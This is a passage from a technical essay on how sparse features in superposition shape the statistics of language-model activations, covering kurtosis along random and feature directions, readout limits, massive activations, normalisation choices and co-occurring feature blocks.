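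Limits of order m² also appear in work on computing with superposed features. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks that output the logical ANDs of many pairs of input features. A network's parameters have to specify which AND appears in which position. There are n! ways to order n outputs, so specifying one takes about n log n bits. With constant precision per weight, a fixed number of m × m weight matrices hold only about m² bits. Such a network can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, and Adler and Shavit proved that the limit still holds if the network is allowed some errors. The limit does not apply to networks that only represent features.

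The two limits have different causes. Adler and Shavit's limit comes from counting bits and doesn't involve fourth powers, random directions or kurtosis. It also applies to a whole family of tasks that one architecture must be able to perform, and, as Shi and colleagues stress, a single task from the family may need far fewer resources. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer from which a linear map can read all pairwise ANDs of its inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the layer's width grows only as the square root of the number of inputs, so a layer of width m gives roughly m⁴ outputs. The paper's construction for deep networks handles only about m^1.5 features per layer, because extra layers have to remove interference before it accumulates. So having more than m²/3 features makes a network's features harder to find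 by their kurtosis, but doesn't necessarily mean the network has reached any limit on what it can compute.

### Reading a feature on a single token

Kurtosis is an average over all tokens, and it depends strongly on how often the feature is active. How well we can tell whether the feature is active on one particular token depends instead on the size of the active value compared with the interference.

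Each active feature with a value of about 1 adds about 1/m to the variance of the projection, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(K/m), or about 0.26 in the example. An active value of 1 is therefore almost four standard deviations from zero and can be obvious on its token, even though the feature accounts for only 3% of the variance along its own direction. The total number of features does not appear in √(K/m), so going from 24,576 features to a million leaves the noise on each token unchanged, although it reduces the kurtosis along a feature direction from 1.5 to 0.22.

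*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of the readings when feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and exactly K features are active, all with value 1. On a given token, the readings of inactive features are independent normal variables with mean zero and a standard deviation close to √(K/m). The readings of active features have almost the same spread around their average, which is the squared length of the activation vector divided by K. In 768 dimensions, that average is usually within about 0.05 of 1.

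For one token of the example, this means about 24,500 readings spread around 0 and 50 readings spread around 1. The result of applying a cutoff depends heavily on where it is:

- A cutoff of 0.5 catches nearly all of the 50 active features, but also about 600 inactive ones.
- A cutoff of 1 catches about 25 active features and, on average, one inactive one.

With 50 features still active, about nine inactive features exceed a cutoff of 1 when there are 197,000 features in total, and about 44 do when there are a million. More features make detection harder because more inactive ones can exceed the cutoff by chance, but the effect is gradual. At a million features, the kurtosis of a feature direction is only 20% above that of a random one, but more than a third of the features above the cutoff are truly active.

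The same numbers describe the histogram of projections onto one feature's direction over many tokens. In a million tokens, the feature is inactive on about 998,000, which form a nearly Gaussian core with a standard deviation of 0.26. The other 2,000 form a thin shoulder around 1, about 0.2% as high as the central peak. The shoulder is invisible on an ordinary plot, where the histogram looks like a bell curve, but it is clear on a logarithmic vertical axis because active tokens outnumber inactive ones several times over near 1.

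If active values are standard normal, as in the kurtosis calculation, the shoulder becomes a low, wide curve on both sides of the core. In a million tokens, about 650 active tokens and 170 inactive ones lie farther from zero than four times the interference's standard deviation. Most tokens that far out are active, but about two thirds of the active tokens have weaker values and are hidden in the core.

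### Limits on the number of active features

Since the noise grows with K, the number of *active* features limits how well projections can be read. Li and colleagues calculated the width at which a single cutoff separates all active features from all inactive ones on a typical token. The largest of the n − K inactive readings is about √(2 log(n − K)) standard deviations above 0, and the smallest of the K active readings is about √(2 log K) standard deviations below 1. The two groups stop overlapping once these distances add up to less than 1, which requires

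m ≈ K × (√(2 log K) + √(2 log(n − K)))²

In the example, the formula gives about 2,700 dimensions. It is exact only in the limit of large K and n. For finite sizes, Li and colleagues use slightly smaller distances, which lower the requirement to about 1,800. Either way, 768 dimensions are too few for 50 active features, though they would be enough for about 24 under the finite-size version.

Computing with the features takes more dimensions than reading them. In the example, the corresponding formula gives about 8,300 dimensions for getting every pairwise AND right when each AND uses a single weighted sum and all of them share one cutoff.

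These figures assume that the active features are selected at random. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved that if the directions are evenly spread and have small overlaps, a cutoff recovers exactly the active features, with high probability, for random selections of up to order m/log n features. If the guarantee has to cover every selection, the limit falls to about √m, because interference from a random selection partly cancels, but the features in an unlucky selection can all push one reading in the same direction. With random directions in the example, about eight active features are enough to raise an inactive feature's reading to 1 if they are the ones that overlap with it most.

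The explicit condition in the theorem for random selections is too strict to apply at this size. It requires every overlap to be below about 0.07, but the largest overlap among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.21, so Li and colleagues' calculation is a better guide here.

Garg and colleagues proved that any linear readout, including one that does not use the feature directions themselves, needs a width nearly proportional to K² to keep the worst-case error below a fixed level across all combinations of K active features. A width m of order K² log n/ε² is enough to make every overlap smaller than ε/K. The interference from K active features then adds up to an error of at most ε.

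Nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions. According to Li and colleagues, a standard sparse-recovery method can reconstruct a typical set of nonnegative feature values from about 2K log(n/K) dimensions if it knows the feature directions. In the example this is about 620, which is less than 768. So the activation vector can contain enough information to determine all 50 active features even though no cutoff on the projections separates them from the inactive ones. Nonlinear methods do better because they consider the features jointly. If two active features already account for a high reading on a third, the third is less likely to be active. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* calls this "explaining away".

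### Arranging the directions better or worse than at random

A trained network might arrange its features to overlap less than random directions do, but this would help less as the ratio n/m grows. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared overlap of n unit vectors, which averages n/m − 1 per feature, compared with about n/m for random directions. In the example, the best possible arrangement would reduce the interference from 32 units to 31, or by 3%.

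The effect on kurtosis is just as small. If 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions could all overlap equally, the feature's own contribution would rise from 1.35 to 1.44 and the interference's would fall from 0.17 to 0.06. The total would be 1.49, slightly below the 1.52 for random directions.

The arrangement of the feature directions matters much more when n is close to m. With 768 features in 768 dimensions, perpendicular directions don't interfere at all. If the directions are random, each feature contributes only half of the variance along its own direction, and the kurtosis there is 11 instead of 43. The mixing is still invertible, though, as basic ICA assumes, so a probe direction other than w_1 isolates feature 1 perfectly. With 24,576 features, the best probe for a typical feature is barely better than w_1.

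The *largest* overlap leaves more room for improvement. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic data for testing sparse autoencoders, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. According to its documentation, random directions are essentially as good as the optimum at sizes relevant to neural networks. That may overstate how good they are, since the known lower limit for the largest overlap here is about 0.035. Reducing the largest overlap would help with unlucky combinations of active features, but it would hardly change the kurtosis, which depends on thousands of overlaps together.

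A network could also represent some features with less interference than others. Shi and colleagues review a measure called feature capacity, which for directions of unit length is 1 divided by the feature's total squared overlap with all features, including itself. If all features have the same variance, a feature's capacity is its share of the variance along its own direction. Capacities sum to at most m, so the average share cannot exceed m/n, but individual features can have more. If 100 of the 24,576 features each had a dimension to themselves, their directions would keep the full excess kurtosis of 1,472. The other features would share the remaining 668 dimensions, and the excess kurtosis along their directions would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2.

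The directions researchers have extracted from trained networks overlap more than random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured 40 sets of directions, 24 from published sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. For each set, they calculated the average squared interference when every feature has its best possible linear probe, and compared it with the theoretical minimum. Interference was within 0.05% of the minimum for random directions, but between 0.5% and 20% above it for all 40 trained sets.

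Training a sparse autoencoder does not by itself produce this excess. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model had directions within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers, and the directions of the matching autoencoders from the trained model were further above it in every layer. The excess therefore seems to reflect something the language model learned, but this comparison comes from a single model. It's also unclear how closely a sparse autoencoder's directions match the features the network uses.

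In the example, 20% more interference would reduce a feature's own contribution to the kurtosis by about 30%. Most features would probably lose less, because Borobia and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to a small number of features with unusually high interference.

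## What happens when only a few features are active at once?

Most of the examples so far averaged 50 or 100 active features per token. With an average of three, the projection onto a random direction has an excess kurtosis of 3, the same as a Laplace distribution, and is exactly zero for 5% of tokens. The projection is non-Gaussian because the activation vectors vary in length, not because three terms are too few for the central limit theorem. If exactly one feature is active on every token, always with the same value, all the activation vectors have the same length, and almost every random direction looks Gaussian again.

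### How the tails grow as K falls

The second column below is 9/K, the excess kurtosis along a random direction when features are rare, independent and normally distributed when active. The last column uses the same model, and its values would all be 63 if the distribution were Gaussian.

| Active count K | κ of a random projection | Tokens with no active feature | Tokens beyond four standard deviations, per million |
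|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | practically none | 120 |
| 50 | 0.18 | practically none | 190 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005% | 900 |
| 3 | 3 | 5% | 3,400 |
| 1 | 9 | 37% | 9,000 |

When many rare features switch on independently, the number active on a token has a Poisson distribution with mean K, so the probability that none are active is e^(−K). A token with no active features has an activation vector of zero, so its projection onto every direction is zero, and the histogram of projections has a spike at zero. In a real layer the spike would be a narrow peak, because activation vectors also contain components that the features don't account for.

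Adding dimensions does not make the histogram along a random direction Gaussian if the average number of active features stays fixed. Dümbgen and Zerial give an example with m perpendicular features, each active with probability λ/m and equal to √m when active. As m grows, |x|²/m, the number of active features, approaches a Poisson variable with mean λ, and the histogram approaches a mixture of bell curves. With λ = 3, about 5% of tokens are at zero, 15% follow a bell curve of variance 1, 22% one of variance 2, 22% one of variance 3, and the rest follow wider ones.

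Looking along more random directions doesn't remove the sampling error. In a sample of 1,000 tokens with K = 3, we expect 50 tokens with no active feature, give or take seven. If the sample contains 64, the spike is too tall in every direction. Dümbgen and Zerial proved a general result of this kind. When lengths vary, the sampling errors along different random directions have a common part, which vanishes if the lengths are nearly constant.

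Estimates for trained models are well above the bottom rows of the table. In *stefanhex's shortform*, a thread of research notes, Stefan Heimersheim suggests that GPT-2 can represent only about 30 to 100 features at a time, "if SAEs are any indication". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not be a good indication, because whoever trains one decides, directly or through a penalty, how many of its directions are active per token.

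Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that most people train autoencoders with too few active directions per token. In toy models with known features, these autoencoders mixed correlated features together, which made the learned directions overlap more. They then varied the number of active directions in autoencoders trained on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The overlap rose sharply below about 200 active directions per token, and classifiers restricted to a few of the autoencoder's directions also worked best at around 200. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust their overlap measure more for ruling out numbers that are too low than for finding an exact one.

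If the active features are of similar size, the excess kurtosis of a random projection falls from 0.3 at K = 30 to 0.045 at K = 200, and the projection has no visible spike anywhere in that range.

### Varying strengths and varying numbers

Of the 9/K, 6/K comes from the varying strengths of the active features and 3/K from their varying number. Removing either kind of variation removes its part:

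| | Active values standard normal | Active values always +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Features switch on independently | 9/K | 3/K |
| Exactly K features active on every token | 6/K | 0 |

The strength part depends on how the active values are distributed. For values uniform between 0 and 1, it is 2.4/K instead of 6/K. The 3/K part assumes that features activate independently. It grows if features tend to be active together, because the number of active features then varies more.

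With exactly two active features and normal strengths, the formula gives an excess kurtosis of 3. In this case we also know the whole distribution. Each active feature contributes its strength times its weight c_i, which is a product of two independent normal variables, and the sum of two such products has exactly a Laplace distribution. (This assumes many features and many dimensions, so that the weights are close to normal.)

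In the bottom right cell, the excess kurtosis is zero even for K = 1.

### One active feature on every token

The cross-polytope that Dasgupta and colleagues considered has one active feature per token. Its random projections look Gaussian, but not because of the central limit theorem. The same is true with superposition. If n equally common features have random directions and always have the value 1 when active, the histogram is that of their n weights c_i, which are approximately normal.

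The weights are close to normal because of the geometry of the sphere. Each c_i is the height of a random point on the unit sphere, measured along u. In three dimensions, the heights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a fact that Benjamini and colleagues trace back to Archimedes. As the number of dimensions m grows, more of the points lie near the equator. The density of the height t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((m−3)/2), which approaches a bell curve for large m, as Poincaré showed in 1912. The excess kurtosis is −6/(m + 2), which is −1.2 in three dimensions and −0.008 in 768.

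The total number of features still has to be large. With 20 features, the histogram would be 20 spikes, however many dimensions there are. Diaconis and Freedman's conditions require nearly all pairs of activation vectors to be close to perpendicular. Two tokens with the same active feature have the same activation vector, so this is possible only if tokens rarely share a feature.

The feature directions stand out much more here than in the examples with 50 active features. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the projection onto w_1 is 1 when feature 1 is active and otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.036. A token with feature 1 active is therefore almost 28 standard deviations from the rest. The excess kurtosis along w_1 is about 22, compared with 1.5 when K was 50.

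If each token had one dominant feature, a layer's activations would form n clusters, with each token in one of them. Heimersheim clustered the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using as many clusters as a sparse autoencoder had directions. The clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance, whereas sparse autoencoders often explain more than 90%. However, a tentative run on random data gave 70% to 85%, so the result is hardly evidence that real activations have one dominant feature per token.

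Liu and Han rescaled each activation vector to length one. After that rescaling, even data with K = 3 would look nearly Gaussian along random directions, except for tokens with no active feature, which can't be rescaled because their length is zero. We therefore can't infer much about K from the near-Gaussian random projections they found in three language models.

### Gaussian projections without a Gaussian distribution

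A set of vectors has a joint Gaussian distribution only if its projection onto *every* direction is Gaussian, not just almost every direction. When one feature is active on each token, the data consist of 24,576 separate points. A draw from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would typically lie about 1.3 from the nearest of these points, not much less than the distance of 1.41 between two perpendicular unit vectors. Although the two data sets are very different, their histograms along a random direction are almost the same.

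When k features are active, the activation vector lies in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by their directions. For example, if a token's active features are 3, 17 and 42, its activation vector lies in the three-dimensional subspace spanned by w_3, w_17 and w_42. This is a standard way to describe sparse signals in compressed sensing, the study of recovering such signals from few measurements. *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (2009) counts one k-dimensional subspace for each way of choosing k of the n entries of a sparse vector. According to *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011), sparse signals can be recovered from fewer measurements than they have entries because they lie in this union of subspaces.

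Heimersheim describes the same geometry in language models, calling their activation space "spiky", and credits Dmitry Vaintrob with making the idea clear to him. In his example of eight features in three dimensions, activations lie on eight lines through the origin when one feature is active, and on 28 planes when two are active. When three are active, the activations can lie anywhere in the space. He considers the planes the best picture of a real model, because he expects the number of active features to be much larger than one and much smaller than the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the same assumption, and add that the possible patterns of active features far outnumber the features.

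Choosing 50 active features out of 24,576 gives about 10¹⁵⁵ possible subspaces, each with 50 of the 768 dimensions. Even that many subspaces don't come close to every point. If the feature directions are random, the best choice of 50 features still leaves at least 29% of a typical Gaussian vector's squared length unexplained. With a million features there are more subspaces to choose from, and this lower bound falls to 17%. In real models, the number of active features presumably varies. Heimersheim suggests something like 100 ± 20, which would make the union of subspaces less sharply defined without changing the overall conclusion.

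When only a few features are active at once, moving from one real activation vector towards another should quickly produce vectors unlike real activations. For example, if two tokens have 50 active features each and share none, the point halfway between their activation vectors has 100 active features at half strength. Heimersheim expects the same problem with activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour, unless the added vector combines features that are already active.

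In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that tests whether activations are jointly Gaussian. They moved activation vectors at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards a target in small steps and recorded the effect on the final layer. The targets were either other real activation vectors or draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The final layer changed most steeply after an average of 41 steps for real targets and 52 for Gaussian ones, although both kinds of target were about equally far away. If the activations were jointly Gaussian, the two averages would differ only by sampling error.

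The experiment also suggests that the union of subspaces is too large to describe real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial targets by replacing each active autoencoder direction of a real token with another that is active about equally often. These targets have a realistic number of active directions with realistic strengths, but the steepest change came after 50 steps, closer to the Gaussian result than to the real one. When the targets also matched the angles between the strongest direction and the others, the steepest change came after 43 steps. Real activations probably occupy only some of the subspaces, because some combinations of features don't occur.

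In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) looked for sparse structure directly, using sparse coding, which approximates each vector as a combination of a few learned directions. They defined a score that roughly equals the number of active features on synthetic data when that number is below 20. For the token embeddings of every model they tested, the score was much lower than for Gaussian data. They warn that the method may do worse when features far outnumber dimensions, since sparse data then start to look Gaussian. The fall from 29% to 17% is an example of this, because with more features to choose from, a sparse combination can come closer to any vector, including a Gaussian one.

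### Why do probes respond on most tokens?

A linear probe is a direction chosen or trained to detect some property, such as deception. If each feature is active on only a few tokens, a probe along a feature's own direction should give a large score on those tokens and only interference noise on the rest. But Heimersheim notes that researchers typically see non-negligible scores on most tokens. He says the probe may detect several features at once, or the feature may always be active in the contexts that researchers test. He somewhat doubts the second explanation, pointing to scores on random samples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

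Interference alone can explain some of these scores, but probably not enough of them. With 50 active features in 768 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of 0.26, so about 5% of tokens score more than half a typical active value, positive or negative, even though the feature is inactive. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, only about one token in 700 does.

There is better evidence that probes mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from Gemma-2-2b onto the directions of several autoencoders. They expected directions that mix correlated features to give a wider histogram around zero, and the histogram was much wider for autoencoders with 10 or 2,000 active directions per token than for one with 200. Training can also pull a probe away from the feature direction. Heimersheim explains that if the data also vary along a second direction that overlaps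 with the feature's, logistic regression gets the best separation by tilting the probe away from that second direction. The prediction about interference noise applies to the feature direction, so it may not hold for the probe.

Some features may not be sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines autoencoder directions that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. When the researchers removed the subspace spanned by these directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no dense directions, so the density seems to come from the language model rather than the autoencoder's training. A histogram of activations along such a direction would have much lighter tails than a sparse feature's. Without interference, a feature whose active values are normally distributed has an excess kurtosis of 7 if it is active on 30% of tokens, compared with 297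 at 1%. A feature that is active on half of all tokens, always with the same value, has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible for any distribution.

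## What happens when some features are much larger than others?

So far, we have assumed that all features have similar strengths when active. Suppose instead that 1% of them are ten times as large as the rest. In the example with 24,576 features and 50 active per token, the excess kurtosis along a random direction then rises from 0.18 to about 4.6. The imbalance is even greater in many real transformers, where on a handful of tokens one coordinate of the activation vector is thousands of times larger than a typical one.

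### Counting features by their variance

Let feature i have size a_i, meaning that its active values are a_i times a standard normal number. Its variance is v_i = p·a_i². The kurtosis along a random direction depends on the squares of these variances, so the number of features n gives way to the effective number of features,

n_eff = (v_1 + … + v_n)² / (v_1² + … + v_n²)

This equals n if all the variances are equal, and 1 if one feature has all the variance. When every feature has the same activation probability p,

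κ(u·x) ≈ 9(1 − p)/(p × n_eff)

In the example, 246 features are ten times as large as the others, so each has a hundred times the variance of an ordinary feature. If an ordinary feature has variance 1, the variances add up to about 48,900 and their squares to about 2.48 million, so the effective number of features, n_eff, is about 960. With p at 0.002, the effective active count p × n_eff is about 2 instead of 50, and dividing 9 by that count gives about 4.6.

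Tokens have an average of 0.5 active large features, and 61% have none. The activation vectors of tokens with none have a squared length of about 50, and a single large feature with a value of 10 raises this to about 150. The histogram along a random direction therefore mixes a narrow curve from tokens without large features with wider curves from tokens that have them. About 5,000 tokens in a million lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with 190 when all features have the same size.

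The effective count reproduces the kurtosis but not the whole histogram. If all features were equal and only two were active on average, 14% of tokens would have no active features and would form a spike at zero. Here the small features spread these tokens out around zero.

Large features also make small ones hard to find by searching for high kurtosis. The excess kurtosis is about 550 along a large feature's direction, but only about 4.8 along a small feature's direction. A random direction has about 4.6, and the difference is smaller than the typical variation among random directions, which is about 0.6. When all features were the same size, the excess kurtosis was 1.5 along a feature direction and 0.18 along a random one. The small features are as readable as before on any token where no large feature is active.

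### Large features and frequent features

A feature can have a large variance because it is strong or because it is often active, and these have very different effects. If features differ in both size and activation probability p_i, but are all sparse, then

κ(u·x) ≈ 9 × (p_1 a_1⁴ + … + p_n a_n⁴) / (p_1 a_1² + … + p_n a_n²)²

When all the sizes are equal, this reduces to 9/K, whatever the frequencies. A more frequent feature has more variance but a lower excess kurtosis of its own, and the two effects cancel. In the table, K stays at 50 and 1% of the features are changed.

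| How 1% of the features differ | Effective number of features | κ of a random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 24,576 | 0.18 |
| 100 times as frequent | 960 | 0.17 |
| 10 times as large | 960 | 4.6 |
| 10 times as large, one hundredth as frequent | 24,576 | 0.35 |

The middle two rows have the same relative variances, but their kurtoses differ by a factor of 27. The effective number is therefore a safe guide only when features are about equally frequent. Otherwise, we need the full formula.

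### Lindeberg's condition

The central limit theorem requires more than the common summary that no single term may carry a fixed share of the variance. In the example with large features, no feature carries more than about 0.2% of the variance, and the sum is still far from Gaussian.

The missing part is Lindeberg's condition, which Breheny (2024), in *Lindeberg-Feller central limit theorem*, states for independent terms X_i with mean zero, whose sum has standard deviation s. For every positive ε,

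(1/s²) × Σ average of (X_i², counted only when |X_i| ≥ εs) → 0

as the number of terms grows. In words, contributions that are large compared with the whole sum's standard deviation, on the occasions when they occur, must account for a vanishing share of the variance. The requirement about shares is a separate and weaker condition, named after William Feller. If Feller's condition holds, the sum approaches a Gaussian if and only if Lindeberg's holds too.

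Lecture notes from UC Irvine suggest using sparsity to construct a case that satisfies Feller's condition but not Lindeberg's. Dümbgen and Zerial give such a case, in which the average number of active features is fixed. As the number of features grows, each one is active more rarely, so its share of the variance goes to zero, but its contribution when active stays the same size.

Lindeberg's condition describes a limit as the number of features grows, so it doesn't apply to a single network, which has a fixed number. But we can still calculate Lindeberg's sum for one. With ε = 1, the sum is the share of the projection's variance that comes from contributions larger than its standard deviation. This share is about 1.5% when 50 features of equal size are active on average. It rises to about 43% when 1% of the features are ten times as large as the rest.

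### Constant, dense and rare features

What one very large feature does to a random projection depends on how it varies from token to token.

A feature that is always on at the same value is part of the average activation vector, so even a very large one shifts the histogram without changing its shape.

A large feature that varies on most tokens largely determines the shape of the histogram along most directions. Suppose it takes the values +A and −A equally often and has ten times the variance of all other features together. If the other features add up to a Gaussian, about 75% of random directions have a histogram with two peaks. If the large feature's values are Gaussian, the histograms stay Gaussian, but only because of that one feature. Simon and colleagues found an extreme case in a layer of Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 4 of 4,096 principal components capture 99% of the variance.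 A random projection of that layer is nearly a weighted sum of four numbers, which is too few for the central limit theorem to ensure a Gaussian shape.

A large but rare feature gives the activations heavy tails along most directions. Suppose each document has 1,024 tokens, the first token's activation vector always points the same way and is 50 times as long as the others, and the other tokens' activations are exactly Gaussian. A typical random direction then has an excess kurtosis of about 280, and about nine in ten have an excess kurtosis above 1. The histogram along a typical direction is still a perfect bell curve except for one token in 1,024, which lies far outside it. Diaconis and Freedman's conditions concern *nearly all* vectors and pairs, so an exception this rare hardly affects the overall shape that their theorem describes, but it affects kurtosis much more.

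### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Transformers have both constant and rare large features. An outlier dimension is a coordinate with far larger values than the others. Simon and colleagues study outlier dimensions that are large on every token and vary little, so they are nearly constant features. They distinguish these from extreme values on particular tokens, which other researchers call massive activations.

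Massive activations are still common. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 versions of open models on the same 5,000 text samples. They checked 24 of them using an earlier definition, which requires a massive activation to have an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same vector. Twenty of the 24 had at least one. The largest activation ranged from about a hundred in some models to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it, and model size alone did not explain the differences. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable dense models.

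Three of the four models without massive activations belong to the recent Qwen3.5 family, whose activations are much smaller overall. The older Qwen3-8B has a peak of 17,664 in a vector whose median coordinate is 3.14. A vector of a few thousand coordinates of about 3.14 would have a length of only a few hundred, so a single coordinate of 17,664 can make it dozens of times as long. The factor of 50 in the example above is therefore realistic for some models.

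Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, which pushes its activation vector towards a particular direction. One or two early feed-forward blocks then respond to roughly the square of the projection onto that direction and write enormous values into a few coordinates. Later layers carry these values until blocks near the end cancel them. In all seven models the researchers tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Some full stops and line breaks produce them too.

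The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions, and in Llama 2 7B the affected tokens' vectors are almost parallel. In the terms used here, this is one feature with a fixed direction that is active on very few tokens and extremely strong. It mostly marks a position, so it isn't a feature of the text in the usual sense.

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which means that other tokens attend strongly to them regardless of their meaning. But the two phenomena can be separated. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design, 520 with a second normalisation step after each block, and 153 with normalisation replaced by a bounded function applied to each coordinate. The models predicted text about equally well, and the attention sinks remained. *Massive Activations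 Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites the reverse case, in which a change to the attention formula removed the sink but left the massive activations.

The choice of optimiser also affects whether outliers appear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser that does not favour particular coordinate axes. The model did not develop the usual outliers. So heavy tails caused by these outliers depend on design and training choices, and a network doesn't need them to represent sparse features.

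### Strengths with infinite variance

All the formulas so far assume that feature strengths have a finite variance. If the probability of a strength above t falls only as t^(−α), with α below 2, the variance is infinite and the generalised central limit theorem applies. Weron explains in *Levy-stable distributions revisited* that a normalised sum of independent, identically distributed terms can only approach a Lévy-stable distribution. The Gaussian is the stable distribution with α = 2, and those with α below 2 have power-law tails.

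When feature values have finite variance, doubling the number of active features halves the excess kurtosis along a random direction. If their tail exponent α is below 2, the largest contribution remains comparable to the entire sum however many features are active, so the tails never disappear. If all the feature values followed the same symmetric stable distribution, projections onto every direction, including the features' own, would have the same shape and differ only in width, so heavy tails could not be used to locate the features.

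A trained network's activations cannot have infinite variance, because its number format limits how large they can be. They could realistically follow a power law that is cut off at some large value. The variance is then finite, so sums do eventually become Gaussian, but *The common patterns of nature* (2009) notes that this can take a very large number of terms, and that sums of practical size often still look like a stable distribution. *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* describes the intermediate stage as a Gaussian centre that slowly spreads into the power-law tails.

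These cases are hard to tell apart from data. Weron simulated 10,000 draws from a stable distribution with α = 1.8 and estimated the exponent from the tail. The standard methods gave about 2.9, which would wrongly imply a finite variance. With a million draws the estimate was 1.83, but only when Weron used a very small fraction of the most extreme draws.

Kurtosis has a similar problem. The excess kurtosis of any sample is finite, and with α below 2 it grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A very rare feature with finite variance can produce the same growth until the sample contains enough of its activations. If kurtosis levels off across samples of 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, that is good evidence against infinite variance, but continued growth is consistent with both explanations.

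### Centring, whitening and scaling to unit length

Researchers usually transform activation vectors before looking for directions in them. They may subtract the average vector (centring), whiten the data, or divide each vector by its length. The table gives the excess kurtosis along a typical random direction for the two heavy-tailed examples.

| Treatment | First token of 1,024 is 50 times as long | 1% of features are 10 times as large |
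|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 4.6 |
| Centring | 280 | 4.6 |
| Centring and whitening | near 0 | about 1 |
| Scaling to unit length | near 0 | near 0 |

Centring activations doesn't change their kurtosis, because the formula for kurtosis already subtracts the mean. It does remove constant features. Simon and colleagues report that in AlphaFold3, centring reduced the share of sparse autoencoder features that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in models with strong massive activations, the mean is concentrated on the same few coordinates as those activations. Subtracting the mean still leaves the rare tokens with massive activations far from all the others.

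Whitening works well when the excess variance lies in a few directions. In the first example, it gives the long token's direction the same variance as every other direction, so that direction contributes very little to a random one. With 246 large features in 768 dimensions, whitening shrinks the large features but can't fully equalise them with the 24,330 small ones, because the small features also extend into the same directions. Whitening also amplifies directions that had almost no variance. In Evo1, the 4,092 components that shared 1% of the variance have almost all of it after whitening. This helped the autoencoders, since whitening eliminated the dead features that remained after centring, but it also amplifies any noise in those components.

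Scaling each vector to unit length removes the variation in length that causes these heavy tails and makes the small features detectable again. In the second example, the excess kurtosis after scaling is about 1 along a small feature's direction and almost zero along a random one. Liu and Han scale their vectors first, then centre and whiten them, mainly because their search for non-Gaussian directions was unstable without scaling. On a million tokens, the search fully converged on 8 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers with scaling, compared with 2 without it.

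Scaled vectors are arguably also closer to what the network uses, because in Llama-style models each block divides the activation vector by its length before processing it. But scaling discards information about strength and makes features depend on one another. When a large feature takes the value 10 in the second example, scaling shrinks every other feature on that token by about 40%. On a token with a massive activation, it shrinks the other features almost to zero.

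The order of centring and scaling matters when the average vector is long. If the average is 15 times as long as the typical variation around it, all vectors have nearly the same length, so dividing each by its length changes little. After centring, their distances from the average can be as unequal as before. Vectors scaled before centring can therefore still have heavy tails along random directions, and removing those tails requires centring first and then scaling.

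## What happens when features occur together?

A passage about football mentions teams, players and scores, so a network's features for these topics are likely to be active together. Features that fire in groups act as fewer, larger terms in the sum, which makes random directions less Gaussian. With an average of 50 active features per token, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is 0.18 if the features fire independently but 3.1 if they fire in blocks of 50. Features that exclude one another have the opposite effect, but it is much weaker.

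### Blocks of features

Suppose the n features come in blocks of b. The features in a block are active on the same tokens, different blocks activate independently, and the active values are independent standard normals. Each feature is still active with probability p, so on average K = np features are active, in K/b blocks.

If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the kurtosis follows from the variation in the squared length |x|². An active block adds b squared standard normal numbers to |x|², and their sum has mean b and average square b² + 2b. The number of active blocks is approximately Poisson. The variance of a Poisson number of independent terms is the average number of terms multiplied by the average square of one term, so

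Var(|x|²) = (K/b) × (b² + 2b) = K(b + 2)

Multiplying by 3 and dividing by the squared mean K² gives

κ = 3(b + 2)/K

For b = 1, this reduces to the familiar 9/K. At K = 50, the formula gives 0.18 for single features, 0.72 for blocks of 10 and 3.1 for blocks of 50. With blocks of 50, one block is active per token on average, and 37% of tokens have no active block.

Blocks leave the 6/K from varying strengths unchanged but raise the other part from 3/K to 3b/K, which is 3 divided by the average number of active *blocks*. More generally, if N is the number of active features on a token and the strengths don't depend on which features fire, then

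κ = 6/K + 3 Var(N)/K²

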